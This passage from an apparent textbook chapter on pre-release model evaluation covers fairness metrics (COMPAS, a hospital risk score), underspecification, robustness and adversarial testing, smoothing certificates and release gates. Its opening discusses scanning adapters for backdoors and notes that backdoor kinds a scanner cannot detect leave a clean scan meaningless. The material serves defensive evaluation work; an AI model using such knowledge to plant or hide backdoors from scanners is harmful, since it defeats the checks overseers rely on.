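Nobody knows how common backdoored adapters are, and the rate probably depends on their source. If one in 20 adapters from anonymous new accounts had a backdoor, about 72% of the alarms for that group would be real. A site with good provenance records could use those records to decide which alarms to investigate first.

False alarms are less of a problem for a bank that scans only its own releases. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the gate would hold up about one sound release in 50, which is tolerable if an alarm leads to an investigation rather than an accusation. When there is no alarm, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 33,000. But this applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the scanner catches 97% of the time. If an attacker uses a kind that it can't detect, a clean scan leaves the chance of a backdoor almost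 unchanged.

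## COMPAS and a hospital risk score: accurate models that treat groups differently

A model can treat groups differently because of the records it learned from, as the biased loan model did, even when nobody has planted behaviour for a backdoor scanner to find. Comparing results by group can reveal this, but different ways of comparing them often lead to different conclusions. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, did well on one common fairness test but badly on another. A widely used hospital score looked fair when researchers checked it against medical spending, but not when they checked it against illness.

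### Three definitions

Imagine a tool that flags defendants it expects to have a new arrest within two years. A flag is a positive prediction. The tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, new arrest | 350 | 210 |
| Flag, no new arrest | 150 | 90 |
| No flag, new arrest | 150 | 90 |
| No flag, no new arrest | 350 | 610 |

Three definitions of fairness give different verdicts on this tool:

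- **Demographic parity** requires equal rates of favourable decisions. The favourable decision here is no flag, which 50% of group A and 70% of group B receive, so the tool fails.
- **Equalised odds** requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who got a flag, which is 30% in group A (150 of 500) and 13% in group B (90 of 700). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who got no flag, which is 30% in both groups. The tool fails because of the false positives.
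- **Predictive parity** requires that a flag prove correct equally often in each group. It does so for 350 of 500 people in group A and 210 of 300 in group B, which is 70% both times, so the tool passes.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and the same percentage of unqualified applicants from the other. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor of repayment. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group.

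*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes demographic parity as well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require similar selection rates across groups, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

A fourth property, calibration within groups, requires that people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity is closely related, but it compares the groups' rates among everyone above a cut-off, so a calibrated score can still fail it.

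### COMPAS in Broward County

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, calculates the score partly from a questionnaire that defendants answer when they arrive in jail. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they describe matching defendants scored before trial to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and counting a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

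| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Correct among higher-risk ratings | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. White defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than Black defendants who were rearrested to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

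Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its main argument was predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating proved correct about equally often for Black and white defendants. The small difference could be chance, and it runs in the opposite direction to the alleged bias. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the score, but that it looks very different to defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classifies as future criminals.

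Both sides calculated correctly from the same kind of table, but they divided by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 Black defendants who were rated higher-risk but not arrested again by all 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again. Northpointe's measure divides the 1,369 Black defendants who were rated higher-risk and arrested again by all 2,174 who were rated higher-risk. ProPublica's figure matters to a defendant who will not be arrested again, while a judge reading a score needs Northpointe's.

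The gap in error rates remains when the cut-off is raised. When the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Criminal history explains part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk rating were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

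### Why COMPAS couldn't pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from a simple identity. For any one group, let

- p be the base rate, the share of people who have a new arrest
- FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that prove correct.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of correct flags is

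p × (1 − FNR) × N

For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.7, for instance, there are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, wrong flags per correct flag. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the result by (1 − p)N, the number of people without a new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

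In the invented example, both groups have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3. Group A's base rate is 0.5, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 30%. Group B's base rate is 0.3, which lowers the first factor to 0.43 and the false positive rate to about 13%. No training method could equalise PPV, FNR and the false positive rate across the groups while their base rates differ, unless the tool produced no false positives.

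The base rates in the COMPAS data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A version of COMPAS with exact predictive parity would therefore have had unequal false positive or false negative rates, but the identity doesn't fully determine how unequal. If both groups had had the overall PPV of 61% and the overall FNR of 37%, the false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The actual gap was 21.

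Chouldechova calculates that, to give Black defendants the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. The false positive rates could also be equalised by giving up predictive parity, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. If the invented tool had false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both groups, a flag would be correct for 70% of the people flagged in group A but only 50% of those flagged in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better option in some cases, even though people with the same score would then get different ratings.

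She also shows how error rates affect punishment. If a higher-risk rating adds a year to every sentence, the average extra time for people who would not have been arrested again is the false positive rate multiplied by a year. With the COMPAS figures, this is 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in preparing the two-year data had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but it had a larger effect on predictive values. With the corrected base rate, the identity gives an overall PPV of about 52% instead of 61%, so nearly half of the higher-risk ratings were wrong.

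### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no predictions. In a closely related result, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that estimate a probability. They looked at three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that of the people who score 0.6, for example, 60% in each group have the predicted outcome.
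- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both are the same in each group. A calibrated score must average out to the group's base rate, so

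p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If the score makes any errors on average, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only other solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the score is always right.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as well as to a model. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions.

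### A gate has to choose

The invented tool would pass a behavioural gate that requires predictive parity and fail one that requires equal false positive rates. More test data wouldn't settle which gate is right, because both measurements are accurate. Somebody has to make a value judgement about which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

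How a model will be used can help determine which fairness measure to choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. In a screening test that only leads to a second look, the main harm is missing someone, so equal false negative rates may matter most. When a court decides whom to detain, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to mean the same thing for every patient, which requires calibration.

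These suggestions are sensible, but someone who worries mainly about victims might want equal false negative rates for detention too, so that the courts protect the victims of each group's offenders equally well.

Adding more metrics to the gate doesn't avoid the choice. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the debate back to educational and employment tests in the 1960s, and shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can fully satisfy any two of three notions of fairness. These are versions of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration that apply to the whole range of scores. The paper also proves that a model can pass any finite list of such tests and still fail another if the groups' data differ at all. In this second result, any difference between the groups' data counts as unfairness, including differences that nobody would object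 to. Well-chosen tests do reduce the largest difference that could remain.

### Is the conflict overstated?

Many practitioners would accept a small gap between groups, and Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that this makes the impossibility results much less restrictive. They derive a formula for a gate that compares false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If the gate allows a gap of γ in each, and the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that it can accept is

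4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

This comes to 75% with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The figure is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes useless models such as a coin toss, which has the same error rates and accuracy in every group. Equal accuracy is also easier to achieve than predictive parity, for which Bell and colleagues found no simple formula.

In the invented example, how small the gaps between groups can be depends heavily on the tool's accuracy. If group A's results stay fixed, the identity can be satisfied only with a tolerance of about 9 points on PPV, FNR and FPR, so 5 points isn't enough. A much better tool, with a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1 in both groups, would have false positive rates of 10% and 4%, and a very small adjustment would bring all three gaps under 5 points.

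Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that came close to equality on all three measures without any loss of PPV. They found one for every list length among Taiwanese loan customers, where 21% of women and 24% of men had the outcome, but none for a Ukrainian language exam, where the rates were 4% and 11%. Because the search used the true outcomes to pick people, a developer who knows only the applicants' details might not be able to find such a selection even where one exists. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) offer a practical method that adjusts a model's outputs to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. They report small remaining gaps and little loss of performance.

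Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they add up the miscalibration within groups and the differences in average score between people with the same outcome, weighting each by how many people it affects and how well both groups are represented. The total always equals

mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − group A's share of people without it)

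They call this the total unfairness budget. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, while halving the mean squared error halves the total. The terms can be negative and cancel out, so some can be large even when the total is small. Still, the link between error and total unfairness is a good reason for a team to look for better data before adjusting thresholds.

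Another reply is that base rates can change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how an algorithm will classify them. An institution could first equalise the error rates, then set fines or rewards separately for each group so that both comply equally often, which equalises the base rates and removes the conflict. But two people with the same classification might then pay different fines because of their group, which many people would also consider unfair. The approach also works only for outcomes people can choose, so it wouldn't help with predicting illness.

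These replies make the conflict less severe, especially when the model is accurate and base rates are similar across groups. Neither condition held for COMPAS, and its false positive rates differed by 21 percentage points, far outside the tolerances Bell and colleagues consider.

### A hospital score trained on spending

All of these metrics compare predictions with a recorded outcome, called the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a model whose label made it racially biased.

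American hospitals and insurers use the model to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether their patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles qualified. The model used one year of insurance records, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year.

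Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, spending and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They first compared the scores with spending and found little difference by race. At the median score, later spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The model was well calibrated for spending, which it was trained to predict.

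Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the same scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score. The scores understated their illness because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several causes for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The model correctly predicted that less money would be spent on these patients, and the hospital interpreted this as a sign of better health.

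To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated selecting patients by illness. They replaced the healthiest white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available when a model makes its predictions.

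The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, which allows a more realistic comparison. The table shows what share of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Training label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
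| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from spending to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a gate that measured accuracy on spending would have given the highest score to the model that selected the fewest Black patients.

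Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and spending, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

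### Why the usual fairness tests pass such a model

Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and a model predicts this spending perfectly. The hospital offers help to anyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five.

A fairness test that uses spending as the true outcome finds no false positives or false negatives in either group, and every patient selected costs at least $8,000. The model therefore passes equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration together, which Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem allows when prediction is perfect. Improving the model's accuracy can't help the Black patients with four conditions, because the model already predicts their spending exactly.

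In symbols, the test checks whether

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white]

where R is the score, C is spending and E[C | R, Black] is the average spending of Black patients with that score. The programme's purpose requires the same equation with illness, H, in place of C. When the hospital spends less on equally ill patients from one group, a model can satisfy the equation for C only by violating the one for H.

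Tests that don't use the label might not have helped either. Black patients were 11.9% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so a check of selection rates would have suggested that the model favoured them. Changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score, because race was not an input.

Hardt and colleagues had already proved a general limit of this kind. They call a test oblivious if it uses only the prediction, the label and the group, as all the metrics in this dispute do. Two situations can give identical results on every oblivious test even though most people would judge one fair and the other unfair. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data came about.

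COMPAS may have a similar flaw, since a new arrest is a stand-in for a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group's recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's, and both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures will be misleading. This flaw is harder to check for than the hospital score's, because nobody has a record of who committed the crimes that police didn't solve.

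In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says developers should run basic audits, including "a parity of predictions", before a product reaches patients. Such an audit would have revealed the hospital score's bias only if it compared the predictions with illness. A gate for a model like this therefore needs at least one outcome the developers didn't train on, such as diagnoses or blood tests, and people who know the field well enough to choose it.

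## Google's stress tests: equal test scores, different robustness

The hospital score treated Black patients unfairly because its model was trained on the wrong label. Even with the right label, training can leave part of a model's behaviour to chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) trained sets of models that scored almost the same on held-out data but differed widely on stress tests. Researchers at Google led the work and first released it in 2020. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores.

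### Fifty copies of one classifier

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The fifty models performed almost equally well on the held-out photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

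The researchers then tested the models on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with common kinds of damage, such as pixelation, motion blur and changed contrast. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report that on some of these tests, performance varied between models by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. The variation on clean photographs was tiny, so the differences in accuracy on damaged ones were much smaller than "orders of magnitude" suggests. Models that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on others, so no model was more robust than the rest in general.

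More training data didn't solve the problem. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the test with thirty versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images. They varied the seed only in the last stage of training.

The Google researchers also tested medical models. One pipeline produced ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the models' results differed more than their held-out scores did. Another pipeline produced ten models that recognise skin conditions. Their overall accuracy was stable, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed.

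Both were research pipelines, and the researchers deliberately validated them only on random held-out images. Some of the spread between skin types may also come from small samples. If two equally good models differ in correctness on a share d of images, the gap between their measured accuracies on n images has a standard deviation of

√(d/n)

When d is 10%, this is about 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 images but 3 points for 100. A hospital that wants to compare models on a new camera therefore needs many images from that camera.

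### Why the held-out score can't choose

Consider a simplified classifier that tells cats from dogs by two clues, shape (s) and texture (t). Each clue is positive for a cat and negative for a dog, and the model adds them up with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = w × s + (1 − w) × t

Suppose that in ordinary photographs the two clues always agree, so s = t. The score then equals s for every value of w, so w affects neither the answers nor the training error. Training therefore leaves w at the value set by the random seed.

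Now suppose that pixelation reverses the texture clue, so t = −s. The score becomes (2w − 1) × s, which has the right sign only if w is more than one half. Two models with identical held-out scores can therefore be right and wrong on every pixelated photograph. A larger held-out set wouldn't tell them apart, because s and t agree in those photographs too. (A backdoor exploits the same freedom on purpose to hide a weakness.)

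The team could tell the models apart by testing on photographs where the clues conflict, but someone must first realise that pixelation matters. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. They recommend that any team whose model is meant for real use define its own stress tests, with help from people who know the field.

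A stress-test result also applies only to the model artefact that was tested. If the retinal team retrains with a new seed, the old model's result on the new camera doesn't carry over to the new model, even if the code, the data and the held-out score are the same. The behavioural gate therefore has to run the stress test again on each artefact. If the team trains several models and picks the one with the best stress-test result, it should confirm that result on new images, since it may be partly due to chance.

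*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates comparisons between medical-imaging models and finds that variation between random seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model is better. Larger language models may vary less between seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, so even large models may differ most on unusual inputs.

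### Fixed suites of altered inputs

The simplest robustness check applies a fixed list of changes to ordinary test inputs, and ImageNet-C is the best-known example. An early description, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), lists 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of each photograph. Developers are supposed to train on ImageNet but not on ImageNet-C, since a model trained on the listed corruptions may still fail on others.

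A pass means the model is accurate enough, on average, under these particular changes. A model that is more accurate on clean images won't necessarily pass. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) found almost no improvement in relative robustness between AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the much more accurate ResNet models. Suites for newer models are larger. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, has 133 settings (42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven other changes).

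*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, an influential early suite of language tests based on software testing. The tester draws a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each type of test. Two columns are for the invariance and directional tests that a lender might run on a credit model. The third is for minimum functionality tests, which are simple sentences with known answers, generated in bulk from templates.

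Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Google's commercial model changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when they replaced one place name with another. BERT and RoBERTa, two research models, had similar accuracy on a standard test set, at 92.7% and 94.8%. But on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. In a small study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

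Those models are long out of date. Current language models handle such sentences far better, but they still react to changes that shouldn't matter. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost to the most harmful change of each type.

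| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they use the most harmful change of each type. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from the worst spelling and spacing changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

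A single change altered the ranking of the six openly available models in 63% of cases. Some of these must have been swaps between models with nearly equal scores, but a team that picks the top model from a leaderboard may be relying on how the questions happened to look.

Average accuracy can also hide instability. Suppose a model answers two questions, each in four wordings. If it always gets one right and the other wrong, its accuracy is 50%. If it gets each question right in two of the four wordings, its accuracy is also 50%, but its answers now depend entirely on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the variance of the results:

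total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Wording accounted for about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper estimates, because the researchers ran each prompt once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation in the answers.

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers, show a similar weakness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026. They made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. Most models coped well with failing tools and new formats, but many still struggled with reworded instructions, and the newest models had improved only modestly. The researchers suggest that companies require minimum reliability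 scores before letting an agent work unsupervised.

The rewording score is the agent's accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1. An agent that newly fails five tasks and newly solves five others therefore gets a perfect score. A company that cares about consistency should also count how many tasks have a different result after rewording.

A high score on a stress test is sometimes a bad sign. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers removed the images from medical questions that were supposed to require them, and leading models still often chose the correct answer. The models must have been using other clues, so their benchmark scores overstated how well they read medical images.

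Different models also fail different tests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five of 40 cases when the testers introduced contradictory information, while Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max stayed correct in those five. All four were equally good at recognising the most urgent patients.

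Results are hard to compare across studies because each research team tends to write its own typos and rewordings. To address this, *perturber* (2026) provides 68 standard text changes that any team can apply.

### Searching for the worst small change

A fixed suite measures average performance under changes chosen in advance. For security, it matters more whether any small change can make the model fail. To check this, the tester limits the size of the change and has a program search within that limit for one that makes the model fail. For images, a common limit lets each colour value move by at most 4 steps on a 0-to-255 scale, which people can hardly see. An image counts as a success only if the model classifies it correctly and the search finds no change that makes the model fail.

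*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives such results for a number of ImageNet classifiers, measured on 1,000 images. All of their developers had trained them to resist small changes. Three had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images:

| Model | Ordinary images | After a single type of search | After AutoAttack, a combination of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
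| Swin-B (2022) | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| XCiT-L12 (2022) | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S (2023) | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

A buyer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one of these models over another, although the last is far more robust than the first. The models differ in design and training method, so the gap between them is not purely due to chance, whereas the gap among the fifty ResNets was.

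Models with this sort of robustness are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with normally trained ones and finds that the gap has shrunk over the years but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

The last two columns of the table also show that the score depends on the search used. AutoAttack found harmful changes that the single search had missed, and it lowered another model's score in the same comparison from 48.4% to 42.4%. An even better search might lower it further.

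A search that finds a harmful change is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing, because anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on the changed input. When a search finds nothing, the result is only that "a specific attack was unable to find any", as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) puts it. The 3/N rule doesn't help here, because an attacker won't choose inputs at random.

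Many defences looked strong in their developers' own tests but failed when others tested them more thoroughly. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes how the creators of AutoAttack re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that most of the original figures were over 10 percentage points too high. The tests are still uneven. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise unverified software and unequal computing budgets, and propose a benchmark that ranks the search programs. A team whose gate uses a search should therefore record which program it ran and for how long, and repeat the test when better programs appear.

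Worst-case testing is harder still for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even the problem of small image changes remains largely unsolved, although it is clearly defined. With a language model, an attacker can write any prompt, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Human testers also still find worse failures than automated searches do. An automated search is therefore a weaker test of a language model than of an image classifier.

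### A certificate for small changes

For some models, researchers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues do this with randomised smoothing. They run the original classifier f on many copies of an image x with random noise added. The smoothed classifier g gives the most common answer.

The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance R of x, where

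R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The formula works because a small shift in the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), when the image moves by a distance r, Φ⁻¹(pA) can fall by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise by at most the same amount. In the example, the gap of 2.56 therefore shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance, so the top class stays ahead of the runner-up for any shift smaller than 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger distance can be certified from pA and pB alone.

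The distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An R of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 steps out of 255 in one colour value, or 16 steps in each of 100 values. But a typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values. The searches above may change all of them by 4 steps, which is a distance of about 6, well outside the certificate.

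In practice, the tester has to estimate pA and pB from a limited number of noisy copies. Even if 100 copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that pA is above 0.933, which gives an R of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, R rises to 1.6. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls the computation required prohibitive, and argues that even a small chance of a wrong certificate is unacceptable where security matters.

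More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each distance. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certificate covering at least that distance.

| Distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
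| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For a given model and a given limit on changes, certificates and searches bracket the true figure:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy after a search

If a gate requires 45% worst-case accuracy at a distance of 0.5, the smoothed classifier in the first row passes, and apart from the small statistical risk, no future search can overturn that result. A certified accuracy of 37% would not show whether the classifier passes, since its true worst-case accuracy could be higher.

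A certificate doesn't rule out failures beyond R, and it offers little protection against other kinds of change. Brightening a whole photograph by a tenth of the full scale moves it a distance of about 39. A picture from a new camera may be even further away, so no certificate of this size would have helped with the retinal models. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If g mistakes a diseased retina for a healthy one, it will make the same mistake on every image within R of that one.

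Smoothing remains one of the two leading ways to certify a model against input changes that are small in straight-line distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The other is to design the network so that its output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. This second method needs no random sampling, and *LipNeXt* extends it to models with billions of weights.

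Neither method carries over easily to the way people use language models. The size of an edit to a request is a poor guide to whether the answer should change, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. Rando and colleagues see little hope of proving that a model won't give harmful answers as long as nobody can formally define which answers are harmful or which prompts an attacker might use.

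## ease.ml/ci: turning a behavioural requirement into a release gate

To turn a stress test or a comparison between groups into a behavioural gate, a team needs a rule for blocking releases. The rule has to allow for chance because the team tests each model on a limited sample. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) presented a system that applies such a rule to accuracy. The user writes a requirement for new models, and the system calculates how many test examples the user must supply and how many models the user can test on them.

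### Conditions on three numbers

Every condition in ease.ml/ci uses one or more of these quantities:

- n, the accuracy of the new model
- o, the accuracy of the old model
- d, the share of inputs on which the two models give different predictions.

For example, the condition n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 requires the new model's accuracy to exceed the old one's by more than two percentage points. The 0.01 is the tolerance ε, the largest measurement error the user will accept. The user also sets a reliability 1 − δ, such as 0.9999, where δ is the chance that the measurement is off by more than the tolerance.

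Users can combine conditions. A popular combination required a small gain in accuracy and a limit on d, because companies wanted better predictions without suddenly changing what their customers saw.

Sometimes the measured value is too close to the limit to tell whether the model meets the condition. The condition d < 0.1 ± 0.01 is true if the measured d is below 0.09 and false if it is above 0.11. In between, the system records the result as unknown. The user chooses in advance whether to reject models with unknown results, which avoids false passes, or accept them, which avoids false failures. Users mostly accepted unknown results when the condition was a minimum standard meant to catch obviously broken models, and rejected them when each version had to improve on the last.

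### How many labels a condition needs

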